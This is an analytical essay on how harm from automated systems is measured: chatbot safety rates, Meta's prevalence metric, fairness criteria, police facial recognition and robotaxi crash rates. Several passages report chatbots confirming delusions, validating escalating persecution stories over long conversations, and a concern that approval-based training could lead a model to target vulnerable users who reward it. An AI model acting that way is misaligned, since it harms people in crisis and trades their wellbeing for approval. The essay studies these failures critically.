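In its October 2025 post, OpenAI estimated that an update had cut the rate of undesired responses about suicide and self-harm by 65% in real use, but it did not publish the rate itself. A 65% cut could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. If 1.5 million people each received one reply about suicide or self-harm in a week, the first would leave 52,500 undesired replies and the second 5,250.

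OpenAI published absolute rates only for deliberately difficult tests. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, its automated grader scored the updated model as 91% compliant, up from 77%. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary use. What counts as a failure is also open to dispute, since the clinicians who rated the model's responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

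In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published failure rates for models from several companies. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 model variants and 157 invented users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and automated judges scored the results. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model. The older models GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 did so in 69% to 82%.

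These rates are per conversation among people in crisis, so they are far more informative about those people than an average over all traffic. But many of the simulated users were meant to be difficult cases, so multiplying Transluce's rates by OpenAI's share of users would not give the number of real people affected. A rate per conversation also doesn't account for people who have several such conversations. If failures were independent, someone who had ten would have an 18% chance of at least one failure at the 2% rate, and a 99% chance at the 36% rate.

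### Rates by topic in Claude conversations

The largest published study of how chatbots may distort people's judgement, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), also counts by conversation. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. It looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would lead people to hold false beliefs, or to make value judgements or take actions that did not reflect their own values. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest for this risk, from none to severe.

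The most common severe problem was reality-distortion potential, in which Claude might, for example, confirm a delusion or supply fabricated information. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily.

On a broader measure, which counts moderate as well as severe potential of any of the three kinds, the rate was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, about 5% each for healthcare and wellness and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development. Software made up around 40% of all conversations, which lowered the average but not the risk to a person who uses a chatbot mainly to discuss a failing marriage. If everyone who discussed relationships had ten conversations about them, a rate of 8% would mean that between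 8% and 80% of these people had at least one with moderate or severe potential.

The share of users affected is unknown, because privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts. The 76,000 daily conversations in their calculation could involve nearly as many people or far fewer. The researchers argue that repeated instances compound, since people who act on distorted beliefs end up in situations shaped by those beliefs. Some harm also accumulates within one conversation. In one group of severe cases, Claude validated increasingly elaborate stories of persecution over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, but each conversation counts only once. Rules that require companies to report single serious incidents can also miss this accumulation.

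Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that this potential had led to harm. They found that people adopted distorted beliefs and acted on them in 0.048% of conversations, and took actions that they appeared to regret or that did not fit their values in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably underestimates, because someone who comes to regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so. Users' ratings are a poor substitute for such reports. In a separate set of conversations on which users had given feedback, those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average. Training on approval is therefore a concern, because a model could learn to target the vulnerable users who reward it.

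### Meta's measure and its survey

Social media companies faced the same choice of unit years earlier. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reports a "prevalence" based on views, whereas criminologists use the term for a count of people. *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, by CCDH, a campaign group that studies online harm, explains that Meta estimates the number of views of content that breaks its rules and divides it by all views on the platform.

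Meta also had a survey that counted people. Arturo Béjar, an engineer who had led Facebook's work on user safety, ran the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF) survey in 2021 after returning as a consultant. It asked Instagram users whether they had encountered any of 22 kinds of harm in the previous seven days. CCDH puts the number surveyed at almost 240,000, while *Meta’s highest executives neglected to help prevent sexual harassment of children* (Tsuji, 2025) gives 270,000 responses. Among users aged 13 to 15, 13% said they had received an unwanted sexual advance in those seven days.

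Béjar's *How To Reduce the Sexual Solicitation of Teens on Instagram* compares two measures of bullying and harassment on the platform. In 2021 Meta put the prevalence at 0.08%, or eight views in 10,000. Over the same period, 28% of people surveyed said they had witnessed it in the past week.

According to Béjar, Meta responds to reports of harm by citing prevalence, its investment in moderation and its safety features. He says senior executives already knew the survey's figures or accepted them when he presented them, but took no action. A per-view measure applies the same rules to every view and does not depend on users' memories, so it can help a company tell whether its moderators are removing more prohibited content, but it does not measure how many people had bad experiences in a given week.

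The 28% figure is a share of people over a week and the 0.08% figure is a share of views, so dividing one by the other would not show that Meta understated bullying by a factor of 350, even if both were perfectly accurate. If each view independently had a 0.08% chance of showing bullying, 28% of users would see some after about 410 views a week, or 59 a day. If witnesses saw it three or four times each, which is the average CCDH reports for hate speech, self-harm content and unwanted sexual advances, the two figures would be consistent at roughly 1,200 views a week.

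The two measures also count different events. Meta's covers content that breaks its written rules, while the survey counted what users recognised and remembered as bullying. A hurtful comment that Meta permits could appear in the survey but not in the prevalence figure. No ratio can be calculated for the 13% figure because, according to Béjar, Meta published no measure of unwanted sexual advances.

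A view is an especially poor unit for measuring unwanted advances. In the survey, 69% of users who had received them said some had come through direct messages. A message that propositions one child may be viewed only once, while a widely shared post may be viewed a million times, so a per-view average gives the post a million times the weight.

Some newer obligations apply to each young user. Geo News reported that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion and limit teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram to settle claims that it had designed the platforms to addict children. The limit restricts each teenager's exposure but does not cap the amount of harm.

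### Safeguards that follow the user

Chatbot companies have begun to look beyond single messages when they try to prevent harm. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that safeguards can weaken in long interactions. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might eventually give an answer that its safeguards should prevent. Tests that use only short conversations would miss this failure. By October, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because failure was likely.

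OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the next step, which was to connect separate conversations through "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger. If someone expresses suicidal intent in one conversation and asks an apparently ordinary question in another, the note can help the model recognise what the question may mean. A specially trained model writes the notes, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. The leaked certificate case in agent research was similar, because each action looked legitimate without the history.

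OpenAI tested the new safeguards on conversations that imitated high-risk situations. It reported these improvements in how often the model gave the intended safe response:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI gave no starting rates. If the 50% is a relative improvement, it could mean a rise from 20% safe responses to 30%, or from 60% to 90%. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy over more than 4,000 evaluations. Users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without them.

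The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not emotional dependence, which OpenAI reported in as many users per week as explicit suicidal planning or intent. Using a person's history in this way can make the next failure less likely, but unlike a per-user limit, it does not count the failures that person has already suffered or set a maximum.

ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026, has another safeguard that applies to each user, a reminder to take a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). But OpenAI reported the results by conversation. In nearly half of the teenage conversations where a reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. The result would be the same if every teenager heeded about half of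 the reminders, or if half of the teenagers always stopped and the other half, who are the ones who need protection, never did.

A safeguard that relies on accumulated history can fail in the opposite way, by missing a single severe event. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, tested the alerts that ChatGPT for Teens is supposed to send to parents. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, but no alerts arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. The institute infers that the alerts depend on an account's history rather than the severity of what a teenager writes.

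OpenAI disputes the test. It told Reuters that linking accounts and activating alerts can take hours, so much of the testing may have finished too early. Common Sense Media replied that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alerts. The test was too small to show how the alerts work. But if the institute is right, a teenager in crisis on the first day would not trigger an alert until a pattern had formed.

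### The cost in privacy

An operator has to link a person's conversations to know that twenty of them were harmful, and these are often the ones that person would least want anyone to keep. OpenAI's safety summaries reduce the intrusion by recording only facts relevant to safety and expiring after a limited time. But even a short note that someone has considered suicide is sensitive, and a mistaken note could affect how the chatbot responds to that person in later conversations.

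Companies differ on how much data they need to keep. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention from business customers who want to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI was testing a system called Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related interactions and sends the company a narrow safety signal without the underlying text. Customers could keep the data on their own computers or hold the keys to encrypted copies. Both companies accept that some risks become visible only over time, but OpenAI's system suggests that a company may be able to detect them without keeping readable transcripts. However, that system was designed for business customers and to detect misuse by users, not to count a chatbot's harm to a member of the public.

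Retained conversations can also serve other purposes. OpenAI has kept some user data from April to September 2025 because it was legally required to during its dispute with the *New York Times*, and only a small legal and security team can access it. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, based on leaked documents, that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts, some with sensitive personal information, to help improve OpenAI's models. Human reading is also hard to scale. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with the millions of messages it had to search.

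How a company responds after detection also affects privacy. In 2025 OpenAI said it might tell the police about imminent threats to other people, but was not referring cases of self-harm to them, out of respect for users' privacy. Users who expected to be reported to the police might stop describing their distress, which would give the chatbot less chance to direct them to help.

An operator can enforce a per-user limit with less information than a chatbot requires to respond well to a person in crisis. The chatbot must use some of the content of earlier conversations to interpret an ambiguous question, while the operator needs only a count of harmful replies for each account, which could expire after 30 days. The operator could publish how many accounts received at least one, five or twenty such replies without identifying them. Automated classifiers would still have to examine the conversations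 to produce the count, and their errors would most often affect people who use the chatbot heavily. Privacy is therefore a good reason to collect little data and delete it quickly, but it does little to justify measuring harm only per message.

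## What does an average over all users permit against a group?

A limit on the average over all users gives little protection to a small group of them, just as it gives little to a single deployment. The overall rate is a weighted sum of the groups' rates:

overall rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_k r_k

where w is a group's share of users and r is the share of its members who suffer harm. Take a chatbot with a limit of 0.1% of users harmed per month. Of its users, 99% write in English and face a rate of 0.05%, and the other 1% write in Welsh. English speakers use up 0.99 × 0.05%, or 0.0495 percentage points, of the limit. That leaves 0.0505 points for Welsh speakers, and dividing by their 1% share gives a permitted rate of 5.05%, about a hundred times the rate for English speakers. With a million users, 495 English speakers and 505 Welsh speakers would suffer harm.

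The less harm the majority suffers, the more an average over all users permits for the minority. If the rate for English speakers falls to 0.04%, the permitted rate for Welsh speakers rises to 6.04%. If English speakers suffer no harm at all, it rises to 10%, the maximum under Rahman and colleagues' bound of α/s. When total harm falls but harm to one group rises, the change is a risk transfer. This can also happen on the roads when robotaxis replace human drivers.

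The weights depend on the averaging unit. Under a limit per conversation, a group's weight w is its share of conversations. If Welsh speakers have half as many conversations each as English speakers, their weight is about 0.5%, and their permitted rate is about 10% instead of 5.05%. A group that uses a chatbot less because it works badly for them therefore gets less protection from the average.

### Equal rates, the worst group and the worst mix

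Research on fairness in machine learning offers several alternatives to the average. They can favour different systems, as in this invented choice between three:

| | Majority (90% of users) | Minority (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 1% | 10% | 1.9% |
| System 2 | 2% | 6% | 2.4% |
| System 3 | 7% | 7% | 7% |

System 1 has the lowest average. Only System 3 satisfies equal error rates, a criterion that requires the same rate in every group. This criterion alone permits any amount of harm, as long as the rate is the same in every group. Adding a 0.1% limit on the average limits every group to 0.1%, because when all groups have the same rate, that rate is the average.

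Someone also has to decide which errors to equalise. Suppose that in each of two groups, a fraud detector catches 80% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. If 20% of the first group's claims are fraudulent, two-thirds of its flagged claims will be fraudulent. If only 2% of the second group's claims are fraudulent, 14% of its flagged claims will be. The error rates are equal, but a flag is much weaker evidence against a member of the second group.

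Minimax fairness selects the system whose worst-served group has the lowest rate, which is System 2. It permits a gap between groups as long as closing the gap would not help the worst-served one. It sets no ceiling, so a 6% rate for the minority is permitted if no available system does better. It also gives no weight to harm outside the worst-served group. A fourth system with a rate of 5.9% for both groups would rank above System 2, although among a million users it would harm 100 fewer members of the minority and 35,100 more members of the majority.

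Unlike both of these criteria, distributionally robust optimisation does not require a list of groups. A developer normally trains a model to minimise its average loss over its actual users. This method instead minimises the average loss on the worst of many possible mixes of users, all fairly close to the actual mix. If every group that makes up at least 1% of users counts as one of these mixes, the method limits the average loss of each such group, even one that nobody has identified.

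The method adds little to a limit on harms that either happen or don't. If 0.1% of users suffer harm, the worst-served 1% includes all of them and has a rate of 10%, but the ordinary average already implies that ceiling for any group of that size. The method is more useful in training, where losses come in degrees and a developer can reduce the largest ones. But some of the largest losses may come from mislabelled data, and fitting the model to those will not improve it for any users.

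### Groups within groups

Every group on a list can pass a test while an overlap between them fails it. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 10% of young men and 10% of older women, but no young women or older men. If these four subgroups are the same size, the wrongful rejection rate is 5% for men, women, younger people and older people. Kearns and colleagues, in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

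An auditor could check every combination of attributes, but the number grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 complete combinations, and more than 59,000 groups if a group may leave some attributes unspecified. Kearns and colleagues instead define the groups by a class of rules, such as all simple formulas over the protected attributes, and have an auditor search for the group with the worst violation.

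Searching for an unfairly treated group is provably as hard as a known problem in machine learning, finding a rule that predicts labels somewhat better than chance even when there may be no rule that predicts them well. Suppose a system accepts half of all applicants. If some group has an unusually high acceptance rate, membership in that group predicts the system's decisions better than a coin toss. An auditor who finds such a rule has therefore found the unfairly treated group, and the reverse also holds. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) says that the problem is hard in the worst case but that ordinary learning methods can often handle it. It also describes later experiments in which common fairness methods frequently passed the test for each listed attribute but still failed substantially for combinations of attributes.

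To build a fair system, Kearns and colleagues set up a game between a learner, which looks for the most accurate system that meets the constraints so far, and an auditor, which looks for the group that system treats worst. The resulting system can still have large gaps for small groups, because the criterion multiplies each gap by the group's size. A tolerance of 0.1 percentage points allows a gap of 10 points for a group that makes up 1% of the relevant population. A practical reason for this weighting is that nobody can reliably estimate a tiny group's rate from a sample.

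Multicalibration applies a similar idea to predictions of risk. Predictions are calibrated if, for example, harm follows in 2% of the cases given a 2% risk. Suppose a model assigns a 2% risk to 1,000 English replies and 1,000 Welsh ones, and 5 of the English replies and 35 of the Welsh ones turn out to be harmful. The model is calibrated overall, because 40 in 2,000 is 2%, but it overstates the risk in English and understates it in Welsh. Multicalibration requires predictions to be calibrated within every group in a large collection, including overlapping groups. An operator who blocks risky replies would then no longer let through too many harmful Welsh replies because the model understated their risk. But accurate prediction doesn't limit harm. A model can be perfectly multicalibrated while correctly predicting a risk of 0.05% for English speakers and 5.05% for Welsh speakers.

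*Average Individual Fairness* (2019) moves from groups to individuals. Its criterion applies to people who each face many decisions, and requires everyone's error rate, averaged over those decisions, to be about the same. This rules out a system that makes all its mistakes about the same few people, which even a test of every subgroup might miss. However, the average is now over one person's decisions, which can differ greatly in importance. If two people each face 100 decisions and two errors, one might get two bad film recommendations while the other loses a loan and a medical referral. The criterion also allows a small share of people to fall outside the tolerance, and the common error rate can be high. Someone who faces only one decision, such as a single job application, has no set of decisions to average over.

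### When badly served users leave

An average over users covers only those who still use the service. Under System 1 above, 1% of the majority and 10% of the minority suffer harm, for an average of 1.9%. If half of the minority leave, the average falls to about 1.5%, and if all of them leave, it falls to 1%, even though the risk to each remaining user is unchanged.

In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018), Hashimoto and colleagues show that a model that starts out fair can become unfair as it is repeatedly retrained to minimise average loss. In their model, the number of users in a group depends on how many join and how many stay, and fewer stay as their losses rise. Suppose 100 people join each of two groups every month, and 90% of one group's users and 80% of the other's stay from each month to the next. The groups settle at 1,000 and 500 users. A developer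 who retrains the model to minimise average loss then gives the smaller group half as much weight as the larger one. The model may therefore serve the smaller group worse, and more of its members may leave, which would reduce its weight further.

They argue that minimising the worst group's loss should slow the process if people are more likely to stay when their losses are lower. They use distributionally robust optimisation because a developer may not know who belongs to which group. In a test with a text-autocomplete tool, this method improved minority users' satisfaction.

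*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) found that imposing seemingly fair criteria at each round can make a group's share of users shrink faster if the criteria equalise something other than what drives people away. For example, a lender might equalise approval rates while customers leave because of wrong decisions.

### Police facial recognition in the UK

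People scanned by the police have not chosen to use the system and can't easily leave it. London's Metropolitan Police uses live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives a false alert rate of 0.0003% for September 2024 to September 2025, or 10 people out of more than three million faces. Officers did not stop four of them, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested none.

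According to POST, Parliament's office for science and technology, 2,067 of the force's 2,077 alerts were correct. The error rate per alert was therefore about 0.5%, more than 1,400 times the rate per face. The rate per face measures the risk to a passer-by, but an officer deciding how far to trust the camera needs the rate per alert.

Eight of the 10 people were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The police said that the sample was very small and that any demographic imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether eight in ten is surprising depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If alerts were independent and equally likely for everyone, the chance of eight or more involving Black people would be about 5% if half of those scanned were Black, about 1% if 40% were, and less than 1 in 10,000 if 20% were. The watchlist's make-up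 could also matter, because a false alert requires a resemblance to someone on it.

If Black people accounted for a fifth of three million faces scanned, the false alert rate would be about 0.0013% for Black people and 0.00008% for everyone else. The average rate would then be well below a limit of 0.001%, but the rate for Black people would exceed it. Three fewer false alerts for Black people would lower their rate to about 0.0008%, so this comparison depends on a handful of events. Other counts are just as small. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* gives 12 false alerts for another year. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports one false match among more than 500,000 faces scanned by rail police, which provides almost no information about differences between groups.

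A false alert can matter to the person even without an arrest. Shaun Thompson, whom a camera wrongly identified in February 2024, told the BBC that the stop was "intimidating" and "aggressive". He and the campaign group Big Brother Watch challenged the force's policy in court, but the court ruled it lawful.

Police also search the Police National Database for a suspect's face after a crime. This retrospective search produced far more false matches in a laboratory test. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the database's algorithm with photographs of 401 volunteers and about 180,000 police custody images. The algorithm scores each possible match for similarity and returns those above a threshold. In 3,914 searches, the person photographed was not in the database, so any match returned was a false positive. Other searches tested whether the algorithm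 found people who were in it.

| Group | False positives, threshold 0.7 | False positives, 0.8 | False positives, 0.9 | Correct matches, 0.8 | Correct matches, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 32.6% | 2.7% | 0% | 99.0% | 91.9% |
| White | 11.6% | 0.04% | 0% | 98.7% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 43.7% | 4.0% | 0% | 99.4% | 97.9% |
| Black | 51.0% | 5.5% | 0% | 99.2% | 86.9% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0% | 98.9% | 83.0% |
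| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 0% | 99.4% | 90.1% |

At a threshold of 0.8, a 3% limit on the average rate would permit a rate of 9.9% for Black women. Separate figures for sex and ethnicity would also understate the problem, because the rate was 3.8% for all women and 5.5% for all Black people.

These counts are small too. The test included 60 Black women, and the standard error on their rate was 2.6 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 15%. The 0.04% for the 168 white volunteers probably reflects a single false match. The difference between white volunteers and the others was statistically significant, but the apparent hundredfold ratio between Asian and white rates is very imprecise.

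The laboratory also showed how much an average depends on the mix of people. At a threshold of 0.7, a search for someone not in the database had a 34% chance of returning a false match when the six combinations of sex and ethnicity were equally common. When the laboratory reweighted them to match arrest figures, the chance fell to 13%, because most people arrested are white men, for whom the algorithm makes fewer false matches.

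A false match puts at risk someone whose custody photograph is in the database, not the unknown person in the search photograph. The two usually, but not always, belong to the same group. In the arrest-weighted calculation, Black women made up 1% of the people searched for but 9% of the top-ranked false matches. The figures were 7% and 27% for Asian men, and 69% and 29% for white men.

The laboratory considers a system equitable if differences between groups are not statistically significant, so a system is more likely to pass a test with fewer volunteers. At a threshold of 0.85, the false positive rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white women, but the variation between groups was not significant. Police run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test, so a difference that isn't significant among 401 volunteers could still affect many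 people.

The Home Office says the algorithm finds over 99% of true matches at the setting police use. In the laboratory's test, it reached that rate only at a threshold of about 0.8 or lower. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

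Officers must check every match and look for other evidence before acting, so a false match need not lead to a wrongful arrest. But a police inspectorate report published in November 2026 found that some investigators did not know a match was only intelligence, not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm that can be set to give high accuracy with no significant variation between groups. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) also proposes a new law on police use of the technology and an independent body to enforce standards.

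### The levelling-down objection

A system can make groups equal by serving everyone worse. System 3 has equal rates, but both groups would be safer under System 2. According to the levelling-down objection, a criterion that prefers System 3 must be mistaken, because nobody gains from moving from System 2 to System 3.

The police algorithm is a real example. Lowering its threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 would reduce the ratio of Black to white false positive rates from about 140 to about 4, but raise the rate for every group. A fairness rule based on this ratio would favour the lower threshold, while one based on the difference in percentage points would favour the higher, because the gap is about 5 points at 0.8 and 39 at 0.7.

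Raising the threshold to 0.9 removes all the false positives in the test. Every group gains from this, and the groups become equal on that error, but missed matches become more common and less equal. The share of Black volunteers whom the algorithm correctly found falls from 99.2% to 86.9%, compared with a fall from 99.4% to 97.9% for Asian volunteers. A missed match may benefit a suspect, but it could leave a crime unsolved or a missing person unidentified.

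One reply to the objection is that equality is only one value among several, so a person can think System 3 is fairer than System 2 and still choose System 2 because it harms fewer people. This reply avoids the bad choice, but an objector will ask in what sense System 3 is fairer if it is worse for the people fairness was meant to protect.

Another reply is that error rates leave out some of the harm. If police cameras lead officers to stop innocent Black people more often than others, the people stopped may also feel that the state regards them as suspects, and their neighbours may lose trust in the police. Equal treatment could reduce that harm even if the number of errors stayed the same. In that case some people gain from equality, so the objection applies only where a gap in error rates has no such effects.

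Requiring equal rates might also lead to better service for everyone, because an operator may tolerate a fault that affects 1% of its customers but would quickly fix one that affected all of them. This depends on whether the operator can fix the fault. If it can only change a threshold, the easiest way to comply may be to make the majority worse off. With more data or a better model, it could improve service to the minority instead.

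A simple safeguard is to reject any system if another available one has a lower rate for every group. This excludes System 3 but not the fourth system, which has a rate of 5.9% for both groups, because the minority does slightly better under it than under System 2. Someone who insisted on equality would still choose the fourth system, even though it harms 35,100 more people in the majority than System 2 does and 100 fewer in the minority.

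A harm budget can avoid levelling down by setting a ceiling for each group instead of requiring equal rates. With a ceiling of 6%, System 2 passes and Systems 1 and 3 fail. An operator gains nothing by raising any group's rate, but it could comply by withdrawing the service from a group. If the chatbot stopped answering in Welsh, it would no longer harm Welsh speakers, but it wouldn't help them either. A ceiling for each group therefore needs to be combined with a minimum level of service, or with a rule that counts refusing to serve someone as a harm.

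## Why can a robotaxi fleet that is safer on average still be judged unsafe?

A robotaxi fleet can crash less often per mile than human drivers while increasing the danger to some road users. It can also keep repeating a mistake for which a human driver would lose their licence. A limit on crashes per mile permits both. Many of the people at risk are pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers who never chose to use the service.

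### Positive risk balance

The usual test for a driverless car is positive risk balance, which requires the car to cause less harm than human drivers would. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, trace the term to a German government ethics commission, which concluded in 2017 that licensing automated driving is justifiable only if it promises to reduce harm compared with human driving. Researchers usually measure harm in crashes, injuries or deaths per mile.

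The argument for the test is that fewer people get hurt. Suppose human drivers would kill 1,000 people a year on the journeys that a robotaxi fleet could take over. A fleet that was 10% safer would save 100 lives a year, so spending five years perfecting it before launch would mean 500 deaths that it could have prevented. Koopman and Widen attribute the best-known version of this argument to a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves, which popularised the idea that a 10% improvement is enough to justify deployment.

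The test also holds humans and machines to the same standard. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of GHSA, the association of US state highway safety offices, complains that people have expected driverless cars to be "flawless while quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause.

But the result depends on which human drivers the fleet is compared with. A new robotaxi on city streets in fine weather has an easier job than the average driver, who may be in a 12-year-old car on a snowy country road. Koopman and Widen note that in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest.

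A comparison with the average car can also credit the software with safety that comes from other equipment. Suppose automatic emergency braking makes a car 30% safer than the average car, and switching on the computer driver reduces that advantage to 10%. The car still counts as safer than average, although it would be safer with a human at the wheel. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy".

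### Waymo's crash rate in four cities

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, does well on this test. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four urban areas. The study was for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund. It came out in July 2026 but covers July 2021 to December 2024.

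| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

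The main difficulty was that companies had to report even trivial bumps to the federal regulator, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They kept 159, including doubtful cases, and 64 of the 159 involved a Waymo with no human driver. They compared these with police-reported crashes in the same areas and years, leaving out motorways because Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use them.

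These judgements were subjective, but other studies using different methods reached similar results. The difference also remains after accounting for the mix of cities. If Waymo's cars had crashed at the human rate in each area, they would have had about 192 crashes. They had 64, which is 67% fewer.

We can learn very little from the Austin figure because one crash more or less would change it so much. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate there was 4% higher than the human rate, while the study reports 3%, a difference that comes from rounding. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate, and with one more, 55% higher.

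Austin also contributed only 1% of Waymo's miles, so it barely affects the average. If Waymo's cars had crashed there at ten times the human rate, their overall rate would still have been 60% lower than that of human drivers.

The same is true of different kinds of road user. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but this estimate is based on only three crashes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 62% lower to almost four times as high. Waymo's own research, which the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) cites, found 82% fewer crashes that injured cyclists over 56.7 million miles. Teoh and colleagues' estimate is too imprecise to contradict this, and it also includes crashes without injuries.

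Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in the IIHS study. Human drivers would have had about one over the same distance, so even if Waymo's cars were exactly as dangerous, they would have had a one in three chance of having none. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than for human drivers, partly because nearly half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty. An empty car is a real advantage only if it replaces a trip with someone inside rather than adding traffic.

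Teoh and colleagues caution that having a lower crash rate than human drivers does not by itself make a fleet "safe", because the human rate includes crashes by drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Their data end before an August 2025 software release that caused Waymo's cars to start driving past stopped school buses.

### Who is hurt, and how

Koopman and Widen accept positive risk balance as a necessary condition for deployment but argue it is not sufficient. In one of their hypothetical examples, total deaths fall by half, but every person harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. To put numbers on this, suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year, five of them children at school buses. The fleet would kill 500 people, all of them such children, so deaths in this group would be 100 times as high.

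A robotaxi fleet can lower the total risk on the road while transferring risk to an identifiable group, such as road workers, disabled people or people with darker skin. Koopman and Widen argue that the public is unlikely to accept such a transfer, especially if the group is vulnerable. They also apply the argument over time. If a company releases an immature system so that it can learn from its mistakes, current road users bear extra risk for the benefit of future ones.

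In another of Koopman and Widen's examples, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but robotaxis rolling through stop signs cause all the remaining deaths. A limit on the risk to each type of road user would not rule this fleet out, because pedestrians as a whole are ten times safer. The objection is that the company could prevent the remaining deaths by making its cars stop, and that a court would probably find a human who drove this way negligent. The law does not let drivers offset a negligent act against a good record, and Koopman and Widen note that even someone who has saved 1,000 lives is not excused for a homicide.

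US regulators also assess particular faults. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall when a vehicle poses an unreasonable risk, and in practice it applies this standard to specific features and behaviours. Waymo's low average crash rate did not exempt it from recalls in 2026. According to NHTSA, Waymo recalled its software because its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, and again because they might enter closed motorway construction zones. In both cases, Waymo restricted where or when its cars could drive while it worked on a permanent fix.

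Much of Koopman and Widen's argument is a prediction about what the public will accept, and people may reject a technology for bad reasons. They concede that their examples are probably too specific to happen in practice, and that avoiding risk transfer could limit how many lives the technology saves. A strict ban on risk transfer would also be impossible to meet if the groups were small enough. Even a fleet that halved everyone's risk would, by chance, have more crashes than expected with some small group, such as left-handed cyclists or the residents of one street. The ban therefore needs a list of the groups it covers and some allowance for chance.

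The point about avoidable faults is stronger because it doesn't require anyone to give up the fleet's benefits. If a company can make its cars stop at stop signs at a reasonable cost, it can keep the 90% reduction and prevent further deaths. A fault that nobody yet knows how to fix is a harder case, because the choice is between tolerating it and withdrawing cars that are safer overall.

### Waymo and the school buses

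A year after Koopman and Widen published their example, Waymo's cars began illegally passing school buses. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. In September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a bus, then drove around the front of it and down its left side, passing near children who were getting off. NHTSA describes the incident in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) and opened a federal investigation that October.

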